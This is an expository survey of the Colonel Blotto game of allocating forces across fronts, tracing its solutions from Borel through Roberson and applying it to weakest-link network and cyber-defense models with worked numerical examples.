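# The Colonel Blotto game and the defense of many fronts against AI-enabled attack

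## The rules of the game and its first solutions

The Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model of two opponents who secretly divide limited forces among several places. Whoever sends more to a place wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the game in 1921, and it is one of the oldest problems in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* (Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry) quotes his aim as modelling "the art of war or of economic and financial speculation". The forces can be soldiers, but they can also be campaign money for voting districts or research budgets for candidate drugs, two of the uses listed in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020).

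Each player has a budget of force to divide among the contested places, called fronts here and battlefields in much of the literature. Each front has a value that is the same for both players. Both know the budgets, the number of fronts and their values. They choose their allocations at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. On each front, the larger force wins the full value whatever the margin, so 34 units against 33 earn as much as 100 against none. A player's payoff is the total value of the fronts won. Unused force earns nothing, so players have no reason to hold any back.

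Papers differ in how they treat ties. Boix-Adserà and colleagues split the value of a tied front evenly, while Schwartz and colleagues give the front to the player with the larger budget. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) award every tie to one designated player and note that this choice does not significantly affect the main results.

### Why a known split loses

In a simple example, two sides each divide 100 units among three fronts worth one point each. The natural plan, an even split such as 34-33-33, loses to an opponent who knows it and sends 0-50-50, giving up the first front to win the other two.

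The same trick works against any fixed split over three or more equal fronts when the budgets are equal. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the general recipe: find a front to which the other player has sent something, send nothing there, and use the units saved to outbid that player by an equal margin everywhere else. In the example the saving is 34 units, half of that is 17, and 33 plus 17 is 50. With ten fronts the same recipe takes nine of them. Nor is 0-50-50 any safer once the other side knows about it, because 25-0-75 beats it, and 60-40-0 beats that. The chase never ends. (With two equal fronts and equal budgets there is nothing to chase: whoever sends more to one front sends less to the other, and the players take one each. The trouble starts at three.)

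The solution is to choose at random. A mixed strategy draws an allocation by chance, with stated probabilities, while a pure strategy is a single fixed split. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. Blotto is a constant-sum game, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In such games, as Paarporn and Marden explain, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain average payoff whatever the other does, and the other player's equilibrium strategy prevents them from averaging more. This payoff is called the value of the game, and it is the same in every equilibrium. With equal budgets, neither side has an advantage, so the value is half the total, or 1.5 points in the three-front example.

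A player with an equilibrium strategy could therefore publish the probabilities and lose nothing, as long as the particular draw stays secret. This player needs much less secrecy than the one with the 34-33-33 plan.

The solutions rely heavily on marginal distributions. A player's marginal distribution for a front gives the probability of each amount the player might send there, ignoring the other fronts. Because the payoff is a sum over fronts, an opponent's average winnings against a mixed strategy depend only on that strategy's marginal distributions. Every allocation must also fit the budget, so a player can't draw the amount for each front separately, since three separate draws would add up to 100 only by chance. The hard part of the mathematics is finding a way to draw the amounts together so that each front has the right distribution and the total always fits the budget.

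### When the three-front game was solved

Sources disagree about whether Borel solved the three-front game in 1921 or 1938. Paarporn and Marden write that he derived equilibrium strategies for three equally valued fronts and equal budgets in his 1921 note. Boix-Adserà and colleagues write that he introduced the game, in versions with divisible forces and with whole units, "without a general solution", and that he and Jean Ville found the three-front equilibria in 1938. Schwartz and colleagues also give 1938, as do *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) and *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021), the second of which notes the 17-year gap.

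The later date has the better support, including from the contents of the 1921 note. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) goes through Borel's calculations. Borel asked whether a player in a symmetric game could mix strategies to win with probability one half against anything the opponent might do, and he showed that the answer was yes for games with three pure strategies. But a game with three fronts has infinitely many pure strategies if forces are divisible, because a player can vary the amounts for the first two fronts freely and send the remainder to the third. Borel described the game as one whose ways of playing "form a doubly infinite continuum". Someone could easily mistake a result about three strategies for one about three fronts, and the 1921 date may have arisen that way, but this is a guess.

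Borel doubted that a safe mixture existed in general. By Kjeldsen's account, he expected that one would not always exist with more than three pure strategies, found in 1923 that one still did with five, and by 1926 had left the question open. John von Neumann settled the question in 1928 with the minimax theorem, which establishes that every two-player constant-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a value. The theorem does not supply the strategies for Blotto, and its original form does not cover the version with divisible forces, which has infinitely many pure strategies.

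Sobolev (1970), in *On a game of Borel*, studied a version in which each player picks three non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and whoever is higher on two of the three wins. With equal budgets, this objective is equivalent to counting fronts. Neither player can be ahead on all three fronts when their totals are the same, so every play without ties ends two fronts to one.

The game predates the character of Colonel Blotto. Washburn (2014), in a chapter of *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, traces him to *Caliban's Weekend Book* of 1924, where he had to capture as many forts as possible with a limited number of divisions while an opposing commander distributed defenders among them. Paarporn and Marden attribute the use of his name in game theory to a 1950 RAND memorandum.

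### What Gross and Wagner solved

In that memorandum, written for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, set Blotto and an enemy to fight over hills of different value. They scored a hill as plus its value for a win, minus its value for a loss and zero for a tie, so a score of zero in their terms means half the total value in the terms used above. They solved three cases:

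- two fronts, with any values and any budgets;
- three fronts of any values, with equal budgets;
- any number of equally valued fronts from three up, with equal budgets.

Paarporn and Marden mention only the first of these, but the memorandum contains all three. A supplement, RAND's *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, added a general method for equal budgets. Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit the method to Gross alone and list it as covering any number of fronts with any values. Neither document covered unequal budgets on three or more fronts.

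The two-front solution is easy to check by hand. With equal fronts and budgets of 100 and 70, the stronger player has a surplus of 30. That goes into 100 three times with a remainder, so the stronger player chooses with equal probability among three splits, each differing from the next by the surplus: 20-80, 50-50 and 80-20. If the weaker player tries 35-35, say, the stronger player wins one front with the first split, two with the second and one with the third, an average of 4/3. Against 10-60, the stronger player wins two, one and one, which gives the same average. The weaker player can secure the remaining 2/3 of a front by choosing equally among 0-70, 35-35 and 70-0. If one front is worth more than the other, the stronger player uses the same splits but more often chooses those that favor the more valuable front. Once the larger budget is more than double the smaller, the stronger player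 doesn't need to randomize, because they can outnumber the opponent's entire force on both fronts at once.

### The hemisphere

For three fronts and equal budgets, Gross and Wagner described the strategy geometrically, which they thought "handier and more interesting" than a formula. Blotto proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a triangle whose sides have lengths equal to the values of the three fronts. Three equal fronts give an equilateral triangle.
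2. Inscribe a circle in it, touching all three sides.
3. Raise a hemisphere on the circle, like a dome on a floor.
4. Pick a point at random on the surface of the dome, with every patch of equal area equally likely, and drop it straight down to the floor. Call the landing point P.
5. Join P to the corners. This cuts the triangle into three smaller ones, each standing on one side. Divide the force among the fronts in proportion to the three areas.

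The last step ensures that the three amounts add up to the whole force, because the three areas fill the original triangle wherever P lands.

The dome makes the distance from P to each side of the triangle equally likely to take any value from zero to the full width of the circle, 2*r*, where *r* is the radius. When two parallel planes cut through a sphere, the area of surface between them depends only on how far apart they are, not on where they cut. (A band near the edge is smaller around but slopes more, and the two effects cancel exactly.) The same is true when upright planes parallel to a side of the triangle cut the dome. A point drawn evenly from the flat disc would land near the middle too often.

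The small triangle on a side of length *a* has area ½*a* times its height. That height is the distance just described, so the area is uniformly distributed between 0 and *ar*. The whole triangle has area ½*r* times the sum of its sides. A front's share of the force is the small area divided by the whole, so it is uniformly distributed between zero and twice that front's share of the total value. For three fronts of equal value, the upper limit is two thirds of the budget, so with 100 units each front receives between 0 and 66⅔, with all amounts equally likely and an average of 33⅓.

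Against this strategy, an opponent who sends 50 units to a front takes it whenever Blotto has sent fewer than 50, which happens three times in four. Each unit the opponent adds to a front raises the chance of taking it by 1.5 percentage points, until the chance reaches certainty at 66⅔ units. Any units beyond that are wasted. With 100 units, the opponent's chances on the three fronts can therefore add up to at most 150 percent, or 1.5 fronts on average. Sending 34-33-33 reaches that maximum, with chances of 51, 49.5 and 49.5 percent, and so does 0-50-50, the split that defeated the fixed plan, with chances of 0, 75 and 75 percent. Sending everything to one front is worse because it wins only that front.

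So Blotto averages at least half the points, even if the opponent knows his method. But the strategy takes little advantage of a foolish opponent. Against someone known to play 34-33-33 every time, 0-50-50 would win two fronts, while the hemisphere strategy wins 1.5 on average. It averages more than half the points only when the opponent puts more than 66⅔ units on a single front.

The same method works when the fronts have unequal values. If they are worth 3, 4 and 5 points, the upper limits become 50, 66⅔ and 83⅓ units. An extra unit then raises the opponent's chance of winning a front by 2, 1.5 or 1.2 percentage points respectively. Multiplied by the front's value, this is an expected gain of 0.06 points in every case, so 100 units earn the opponent at most 6 of the 12 points on average, however they are divided. The construction fails only when one front is worth at least as much as the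 other two together, because the three values then cannot be the sides of a triangle. In that case Blotto does not need to randomize. He can send everything to the most valuable front, where he can do no worse than tie.

For more than three equal fronts, Gross and Wagner replaced the triangle with a regular polygon, one side per front, and divided the force in proportion to the distances of P from the sides. The amount each front receives is again uniformly distributed, from zero to twice an equal share. With ten fronts and 100 units, for example, no front gets more than 20.

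Gross and Wagner found other solutions besides the hemisphere for three equal fronts. In one, they plotted every possible split as a point in a triangle and drew from a regular hexagon inside it, with the probability density rising steadily from zero at the center to its highest at the edge. Blotto can also roll a die to choose one of six smaller hexagons and draw from that. Each of those can be replaced by six smaller ones, and repeating this shrinks the set of splits Blotto uses toward a snowflake shape with no area. All these solutions have the same uniform marginal distributions, and Gross and Wagner believed, but could not prove, that every solution must. Schwartz and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case and shows that the marginal distributions are the same in every equilibrium, so equilibria can differ only in how they combine the amounts on different fronts.

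The safety argument depends on the opponent having no more than 100 units. If they have 130, the same sum allows them to win an average of up to 1.95 of the three fronts, and it is no longer obvious that Blotto should spread the force so evenly rather than abandon some fronts and contest the others. The problem of unequal budgets on three or more fronts stayed open until the economist Brian Roberson solved it for equally valued fronts in 2006.

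## Unequal forces: what Roberson solved and what followed

Blotto does best with 100 units against an opponent's 130 on three equal fronts if he leaves some fronts empty at random. The hemisphere strategy would guarantee him an average of 1.05 fronts. He can raise that to 1.15 by leaving each front empty 23 percent of the time and otherwise sending it a random amount between zero and 86⅔ units. The opponent should send some units to all three fronts.

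These figures follow from Roberson's 2006 solution, which covers any two budgets and three or more equally valued fronts. The strategies depend on the number of fronts, *n*, and the budget ratio, *b*, which is the weaker player's budget divided by the stronger player's (here 100/130, or about 0.77). Kovenock and Roberson (2008) restate the full solution in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, and Roberson (2010) makes two small corrections to it in *Errata*.

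### Marginal distributions first, then the budget

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson split the problem in two. Payoffs depend only on the marginal distributions, so he found those first, one front at a time, and then looked for a way to draw the amounts jointly without exceeding the budget.

The first step is to compare each front to an all-pay auction, in which bidders pay whether they win or lose, as Kovenock and Roberson (2010) do in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*. Similarly, a unit sent to one front can't be used on another, whether or not that front is won. A player will randomize over a range of bids only if all of them do equally well, so each extra unit must add the same amount to the chance of winning. That happens when the opponent's amounts are uniformly distributed.

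When *b* is at least 2/*n*, the solution is as follows:

- The stronger player's force on each front is uniform between zero and 2/*n* of their budget, or twice an equal share.
- The weaker player abandons each front with probability 1 − *b*, and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution as the stronger player.
- The weaker player wins *b*/2 of the fronts on average.

The last line follows from the other two. On fronts where the weaker player sends any forces, the two sides draw from the same distribution, so each wins half the time. The weaker player sends forces to a fraction *b* of the fronts and wins half of those on average. Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker player's strategy "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger player's "stochastic complete coverage".

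The second step is easy to see with ten equal fronts. A stronger player with 100 units needs a uniform amount between 0 and 20 on each front. They can pair the fronts, draw a number *x* between 0 and 20 for each pair, and send *x* to one front and 20 − *x* to the other. The five pairs use exactly 100 units. A weaker player with 50 units can pick five fronts at random, treat two of them as a pair, and use the hemisphere to divide the remaining 30 units among the other three, which also gives each between 0 and 20. Other budgets and numbers of fronts need more complicated arrangements, and a large part of Roberson's proof shows that suitable ones exist.

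People seem to arrive at roughly these strategies without working out the mathematics. In the laboratory games of *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), disadvantaged players left a random subset of fronts empty, while advantaged players sent a random positive amount to every front.

### Where *b*/2 comes from

The quickest way to derive the *b*/2 result is through the General Lotto game, a version of Blotto in which the budget must hold only on average. A player with 100 units may send 150 in one draw if they send 50 in another. The second step of Roberson's method is then unnecessary, because the marginal distributions can be combined in any way. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, named the game and solved it for whole units, but Beale and Heselden had already used a game with average budgets to approximate Blotto in 1962.

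Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give a short derivation that also works for fronts of unequal value. Set the stronger budget to 1 and the weaker to *b*, and let *v* be one front's share of the total value. Suppose the stronger player's force on that front is uniform between 0 and 2*v*. Its average is *v*, so the averages over all fronts add up to the budget of 1. If the weaker player sends *y* to the front, they win it with probability at most *y*/(2*v*). Their expected gain there is therefore at most

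*v* × *y*/(2*v*) = *y*/2.

Because the front's value cancels out, a bid on any front yields at most half its own size. A total budget of *b* therefore yields at most *b*/2.

Now suppose the weaker player sends nothing to the front with probability 1 − *b* and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution. If the stronger player sends *x*, they gain at most *v*(1 − *b*) + *bx*/2. The values of all the fronts add up to 1, and so do the stronger player's bids, so the stronger player's total gain is at most 1 − *b* + *b*/2 = 1 − *b*/2. The two players' limits add up to the whole value at stake, so neither player can be held below their own limit, and the limits are the equilibrium payoffs.

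In Blotto, a player's bids must stay within the budget on every draw. With three or more equal fronts, the stronger player can still carry out the uniform strategy, so the weaker player still cannot average more than *b*/2. But the weaker player's half of the argument requires occasional bids as high as 2/*n*, which the weaker player cannot make if their entire budget is smaller than that.

### When the weaker budget is very small

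Between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/*n*, the weaker player's average share of the fronts is

2/*n* − 2/(*n*²*b*).

When a player with 15 units faces one with 100 on ten fronts, the weaker player can pick two fronts at random and split the 15 units between them, with every split equally likely. The stronger player never needs more than 15 units on any front, an advantage that General Lotto does not offer. On each front, the stronger player sends exactly 15 units one third of the time and otherwise an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 15. Each unit the weaker player commits adds 4.4 percentage points to the chance of winning a front, down from 5 in General Lotto, so 15 units win an average of two thirds of a front.

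In *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) attribute the drop to concentration. As *b* falls, the weaker player concentrates their force on fewer and fewer randomly chosen fronts, until at *b* = 2/*n* reducing the number further no longer helps.

| Weaker budget, against 100 | *b* | Average fronts won, of 10 | Ceiling from General Lotto |
|---|---|---|---|
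| 50 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |

With at least 20 units, the weaker player wins one front for every 20 units of force. Below 20, it needs more force per front, and at 10 units it wins nothing, because the stronger player can put 10 on every front and wins ties. With 9.9 units, the weaker player would win nothing however ties were resolved. In general, it wins nothing when *b* is 1/*n* or less.

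That leaves a narrow range between 1/*n* and 1/(*n* − 1), where the weaker player's payoff rises in steps. With ten fronts and 100 units for the stronger player, the range runs from 10 to about 11.1 units. If the weaker player has 10.5 units, the stronger player can match them on nine fronts, which leaves 5.5 for the tenth. The weaker player puts everything on one front and wins if it happens to be the short one, for an average of 0.1 fronts. The average stays there until the weaker player has about 10.53 units, enough to beat the leftover amount on two fronts at once, and the stronger player has to hide the shortage more carefully. In general, the weaker player's share of the fronts is (2*m* − 2)/(*mn*²), where *b* is the ratio of the weaker force to the stronger and *m* is *b*/(1 − *b*(*n* − 1)), rounded up. In the example, the average climbs from 0.1 through 0.133 and 0.15 toward 0.2 fronts.

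Neither of the 2010 corrections changes these payoffs. Roberson moved the boundary case *b* = 2/*n*, where both formulas give the same answer, into the lower range. He also withdrew the claim that the stronger player's marginal distributions are unique in that range.

### Opening new fronts

The shut-out at 1/*n* depends on the number of fronts as well as on the budgets, so a weaker player who can't raise more force may still be able to do better by adding fronts. Suppose the budgets are 15 and 100, or *b* = 0.15. With five equal fronts the weaker player wins nothing, because the stronger player can put 20 units on each. With seven fronts the weaker player wins 2 percent of the total value on average, and with ten it wins 6.7 percent. At fourteen fronts its share reaches the *b*/2 ceiling of 7.5 percent, and further fronts don't increase it.

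Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, build this choice into the game by letting both players add fronts before they divide their forces. The weaker player adds fronts when the budgets are unequal enough, while the stronger player never does. New fronts stretch the stronger player's force and give the weaker player more chances to meet a thin defense.

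A player can also gain by giving force away. In their work on alliances, Kovenock and Roberson consider an enemy who fights two opponents, each on a separate set of fronts, and can move force between the sets. Suppose the enemy has 100 units, the opponents have 10 and 80, and the two sets have equal total value and many fronts each. By their formulas, the enemy sends about 28 units against the first opponent and 72 against the second. If the second opponent gives 5 units to the first, the enemy moves about 5 units from the second opponent's fronts to the first's. The first opponent's share of their own fronts rises from 17.7 to 22.4 percent, and the second's from 55.2 to 55.7 percent. The giver gains only if the enemy sees the transfer and responds to it. Kovenock and Roberson suggest that American aid to the Soviet Union under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941 may have worked this way.

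These results assume that unused force is worthless. Defense budgets usually have other uses, and later work by Kvasov and Roberson, which Kovenock and Roberson summarize in their survey, lets players keep what they don't send. The stronger player may then hold some force back. If each of ten fronts is worth as much as 20 units of force, a player with 100 units facing 50 should send only about 71. Sending all 100 would win about 7.5 fronts on average instead of 6.5, but the extra front would take 29 more units and is worth only 20.

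### Fronts of unequal value

Roberson, often credited with solving the game, solved it in 2006 for all budgets but only for fronts of equal value. His approach extends to unequal values if there are at least three fronts of each value, a condition that most real lists of targets don't meet. In 2015 Kovenock and Roberson still listed the game with unequal budgets and unequal fronts as only partly solved. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022) described computing solutions as "one of the major open problems" surrounding the game.

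The General Lotto strategies already allow for unequal values, so the difficulty is again the fixed budget. The 2022 work established that a player can meet this budget exactly when no front's share of the total value exceeds *b*/2. For *n* equal fronts, this is the familiar condition that *b* is at least 2/*n*. For three fronts worth 3, 4 and 5 points, the largest share is 5/12, so the weaker player needs at least 83⅓ units against 100. When the condition holds, the 2022 algorithm computes strategies close to an equilibrium.

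Bichler and Ghosh improve on this by computing an exact equilibrium under the same condition, in a number of steps proportional to the number of fronts. Their procedure bundles fronts so that the amounts in a bundle rise and fall together, which leaves at most four quantities to coordinate, however many fronts there are. The weaker player still wins *b*/2 of the total value.

Their second algorithm works for any two budgets and any front values, provided both players agree on the values. It finds strategies from which neither player could gain more than a chosen fraction of the total value, such as 1 percent, by changing their own. Asking for more precision costs more time, but the time grows only as a polynomial in the precision and the size of the problem. The algorithm relies on rounding by probability. Any good strategy stays nearly as good if a player rounds each amount down to one of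 a limited number of levels, spaced so that only a small probability lies between neighboring levels. Rounding down can't break the budget, and the opponent then has only a few sensible replies on each front: match one of the levels or go just above it. (Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to help improve the running time.)

Researchers can now efficiently compute good strategies for the two-player game with shared values, 105 years after Borel posed it. But there is still no general formula like Roberson's that shows how the payoff changes with the budgets.

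### Fine grids and whole units

The game is simpler to solve if the force is split into small units, but Bichler and Ghosh show that this solution can fail to approximate the one for divisible forces, however small the units are.

Their example has two equal fronts and a budget ratio of two thirds, say 300 units against 200. In one equilibrium of the whole-unit game, the stronger player sends 99 or 200 units to the first front with probability one third each, or 101 or 201 with probability one sixth each, and the rest to the second front. No whole-unit reply wins the weaker player more than two thirds of a front on average, but a split of 99.5 and 100.5 wins five sixths. That split wins whether the stronger player has 99 units on the first front or 100 on the second. A whole-unit split would need 100 and 101 units to do the same, one more in total than the weaker player has. Bichler and Ghosh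 construct the same gain, one twelfth of the total value, for arbitrarily fine grids, because the margins that the stronger player's strategy exploits shrink with the unit.

When forces come in whole units, such as ships or inspection teams, the whole-unit equilibrium is the right one to use. Marcin Dziubiński's *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* gives explicit solutions for many such cases with unequal budgets. For 100 units on ten fronts, explicit strategies now exist against a weaker player with up to 10 units or at least 18. No general solution is known for the range from 11 to 17, which includes the example of 15 above. But algorithms can solve any particular whole-unit game in time polynomial in the budgets and the number of fronts, so a player with 15 ships against 100 can still compute a strategy.

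## When one breach is enough

A defender with 100 units facing an attacker with 50 can expect to hold, on average, 7.5 of ten equal fronts. That is a good result if each front is a separate prize, but a poor one if the fronts are ten ways into the same computer network, because the attacker needs to win only one.

Game theorists call the defender's goal in the second case a weakest-link objective. The defender must hold every front to win, so the attacker wins by taking any one of them. The fronts have no individual values, and a second breach gains the attacker nothing more. The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the term in 1983 to describe the dikes around an island, which floods if any stretch is too low.

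A rough calculation, not a published result, illustrates the difference. Suppose the attacker puts all 50 units on one front chosen at random, and ties go to the defender. The defender can match 50 units on at most two fronts, so the attack succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. The attacker can do slightly better by sending 25 units to each of two random fronts. The defender can put 25 units on at most four fronts, which contain only 6 of the 45 possible pairs, so the attacker gets through at least 86 percent of the time. To be certain of holding out, the defender would need 50 units on each of the ten fronts, or 500 in all.

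Paarporn and Marden give an exact solution for budgets that hold only on average, as in General Lotto. Write *D* for the defender's budget, *A* for the attacker's and *n* for the number of fronts. The defender's chance of holding everything is

*D*/(2*nA*) if *D* is less than *nA*, and 1 − *nA*/(2*D*) otherwise.

In the example, the defender has a 10 percent chance of holding every front. It would have the same chance in the ordinary General Lotto game if the attacker had ten times as much force. With 500 units the defender would hold out half the time, and it would need 2,500 for a 90 percent chance. If the number of fronts doubles, the defender needs twice the force to stay equally safe.

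In the strategies behind the 10 percent, the attacker picks one front at random and sends it between 0 and 100 units, with all amounts equally likely. The defender sends nothing four times out of five. Otherwise, the defender picks one random amount, again between 0 and 100, and sends that much to each of the ten fronts. This can take up to 1,000 units at once, which a security team with a fixed staff doesn't have, so the fixed-budget arithmetic is the better guide for such a team.

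### Why the attacker strikes only once

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) sets no fixed limit on force. Each side buys as much as it likes at a constant cost per unit, and doesn't get its money back on the fronts it loses. The attacker wins a prize if it takes at least one front, and the defender wins a prize if it holds them all. The other rules are those of Blotto, with ties going to the defender.

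In one example with four fronts, winning is worth 40 units of force to the attacker and 200 to the defender. In equilibrium, the defender sends each front a random amount between 0 and 40, with all amounts equally likely. If the attacker sends 20 units to one front, the attack succeeds half the time. The attacker then gains 20 units on average, which equals the force it used, so it breaks even. The same is true for any other amount up to 40.

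Now suppose the attacker sends 20 units to each of two fronts. If the defender has put the same random amount on every front, both attacks succeed or both fail, so the chance of a breach is still one half but the cost has doubled. If the defender has drawn the amounts independently, the chance rises to 75 percent, and the attacker wins 30 on average but spends 40. The attacker loses money on average in both cases, because a second breach adds nothing to the prize.

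Kovenock and Roberson prove that the attacker strikes at most one of these fronts in every equilibrium. In the example, the attacker makes no attack one time in five and otherwise picks a front at random. This is just enough of a threat to justify defending. Each unit the defender adds to a front raises the chance of holding out by half a percentage point. Holding out is worth 200 units to the defender, so the expected gain is one unit, which equals the unit spent.

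If the attacker's prize rises to 80, the attacker now always strikes one front, with up to 50 units. The defender sends nothing to any front 37.5 percent of the time and otherwise covers all four. The switch between these two patterns comes when the defender's prize equals the attacker's prize multiplied by the number of fronts. In both, the defender covers either every front or none, unlike a weaker player in classic Blotto, who covers some and abandons others, because holding three fronts out of four is worth nothing here.

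A single strike is the attacker's best choice only if its forces have some other use. With a fixed budget and no other use for it, the attacker with 50 units did better by splitting them between two fronts.

Real systems also have backups, and Kovenock and Roberson allow for groups of fronts in which the defender needs to hold only one, so the attacker must take every front to break the group. The attacker still strikes at most one target, either a single essential front or a whole group of backups, and the defender guards at most one randomly chosen front in each group. In their measure of the defender's exposure, an essential front counts as 1 and a whole group of five backups counts as one fifth. A system with six essential fronts and two groups of five backups totals 6.4, so the defender has the upper hand if their prize is more than 6.4 times the attacker's. If all sixteen fronts were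 essential, it would have to be more than 16 times.

In a working paper on network connectivity, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) reach a similar result for an attacker who wants to cut a network apart. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes one random set of nodes containing no more nodes than the cut requires.

As in classic Blotto, the defender's draw must stay secret. Kovenock and Roberson have in mind defenders who can hide their forces or move them around quickly, such as border patrols or teams that monitor a network at random.

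### When the larger force can lose

So far the larger force has always won. In practice a well-defended server can fall to a lucky guess, and a contest success function allows for this by turning both sides' efforts into a chance of winning. A common one gives the attacker, with force *a* against *d*, a chance of

*a*^*r* / (*a*^*r* + *d*^*r*).

The number *r* sets how much effort matters compared with luck. Under the lottery rule, *r* = 1 and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. As *r* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, which is the auction rule.

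Under the lottery rule, the first few units an attacker sends to a front raise its chance of success the most, which favors spreading out. Suppose the defender has 16 units on each of four fronts and the attacker has 16 in total. Sending all 16 to one front gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of a breach (16/32). Sending 4 to each front gives a 20 percent chance on each, but a 59 percent chance of at least one breach if the outcomes are independent. Under the auction rule, all four of these smaller attacks would fail.

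Clark and Konrad found an equilibrium for this game in 2007, and *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) proves that it is the only one. The attacker always strikes every front with the same force. With four fronts, a prize of 40 for the attacker and a prize of 200 for the defender, the attacker sends 3.2 units to each front and the defender sends 16.1. Each front falls one time in six, and at least one falls 52 percent of the time. If the attacker's prize is 80, the attacker sends 5.3 units to each front. Five times out of six, the defender sends 15.8 units to each front, and the rest of the time it sends none.

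So under one rule the attacker concentrates on a single front, and under the other it makes weak attempts on all of them. A defender who prepares for the wrong attack will misread what they see. It is hard to say in advance which rule suits a given system. Kovenock and Roberson argue that the auction rule is useful well beyond the case where luck plays no part, because in a contest over a single front every *r* above 2 leads to the same equilibrium payoffs.

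### The laboratory test

Kovenock and colleagues tested both predictions on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each game had one attacker, one defender and four fronts. The defender's prize was always 200 tokens, and the attacker's was 40 in some rounds and 80 in others. Each student played 20 rounds at each attacker prize, 10 as attacker and 10 as defender, with a new random opponent every round. Students forfeited every token they allocated and received cash for four randomly chosen rounds.

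The last two columns below compare how often the attacker should win in equilibrium, calculated from the strategies above, with how often attackers actually won.

| Rule | Attacker's prize | Fronts attacked in equilibrium | Attackers who chose at most one front | Attacker wins, equilibrium | Attacker wins, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 40 | one or none | 89% | 40% | 33% |
| Auction | 80 | one | 81% | 69% | 68% |
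| Lottery | 40 | all four | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| Lottery | 80 | all four | 51% | 74% | 68% |

The students behaved much as they should have under the auction rule but not under the lottery rule. In the lottery, they attacked one front or none more than half the time, and all four only 24 percent of the time with the smaller prize and 32 percent with the larger.

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people put their tokens on one front simply because they see they need only one success. This would also explain the good fit under the auction rule, where the obvious choice is the equilibrium. If so, the 89 and 81 percent support the theory less than they seem to, since students who had not worked out the equilibrium would have done the same.

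It is less clear whether the habit reduced their earnings much. Among attackers who didn't drastically overspend, those who struck all four fronts under the lottery rule earned more on average than those who struck one (6.66 tokens against 3.83 with the smaller prize, and 29.47 against 23.39 with the larger). But the heaviest spenders also tended to attack all four fronts, and the difference nearly disappears when they are included.

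Defenders stayed closer to the theory. Under the auction rule with the larger prize for the attacker, they should have covered all four fronts 62.5 percent of the time and none the other 37.5 percent. They actually covered all four 62 percent of the time and none 30 percent. Both sides overspent, by roughly 10 to 22 percent under the auction rule and 21 to 47 percent under the lottery rule. Overspending is common in laboratory contests of this kind.

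### Models of cyber-defense

Several security models are based on Blotto and General Lotto, and what counts as a front varies among them. In *Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Dynamic Cloud Storage* (2018), the fronts are storage devices, the force is computer processors, and the attackers are intruders who try to stay in a system for a long time. One simulation ran for 3,000 time slots with 21 defending processors and 4 attacking ones, and the amount of data on each device changed every 1,000 slots.

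In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) treat types of attack, such as phishing, malware and ransomware, as the fronts. A single successful attack of any type compromises the system. The attacker has a separate budget for each type. The defender has several kinds of resource, each with its own budget, and a table of weights records how well each kind works against each type of attack. For example, staff training might help against phishing but do little against malware.

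With two types of attack, the value of the game has an exact formula. Suppose the attacker has 3 units for the first type and 1 for the second. The defender has 1 unit of a specialist resource that works only against the first type, and 4 units of another that works only against the second. By the formula, the defender prevents any breach 15 percent of the time. If the second resource also works against the first type at 80 percent strength, the defender should move about 55 percent of that resource to the first type, which doubles the chance of preventing a breach to 30 percent. The gain is largest when specialist resources are scarce.

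For more than two types, the paper proves only upper and lower limits on the defender's chances. In a randomly generated case with five types, the two limits differed by less than one part in ten million, so the same method probably gives the exact value there too. All the paper's examples use invented budgets and weights, and it reports no attack data.

An attacker may have too few people to strike several fronts at once, or the fronts may be too far apart. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, study this limit in a General Lotto game that still counts the value of the fronts won. In their example, three fronts hold one half, one third and one sixth of the total value. With equal budgets, an unrestricted attacker wins half the value on average, while one who can strike only one front at a time wins 30 percent. When the restricted attacker has only a tenth of the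 defender's budget, the best plan Paarporn and Marden found strikes the least valuable front most often, 55 percent of the time, because the defender guards the others more heavily. These are also numerical examples, with no attack data.

In General Lotto with a weakest-link objective, limiting the attacker to one front would not weaken it, because its best strategy already strikes only one. So the fact that a small group can run only one operation at a time gives a defender little reassurance.

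*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) scores a defense by its worst front. The two sides divide their forces and then play a small separate game on each front, and the overall score is the lowest average result on any front. This is milder than the weakest-link objective. If each of ten fronts holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the score is 90 percent, but all ten hold together only 35 percent of the time. Because the score is the lowest of several averages rather than an average itself, von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply, and there may be no equilibrium when both sides divide forces. An equilibrium does exist if only the defender has whole units to divide, and a computer can find it efficiently.

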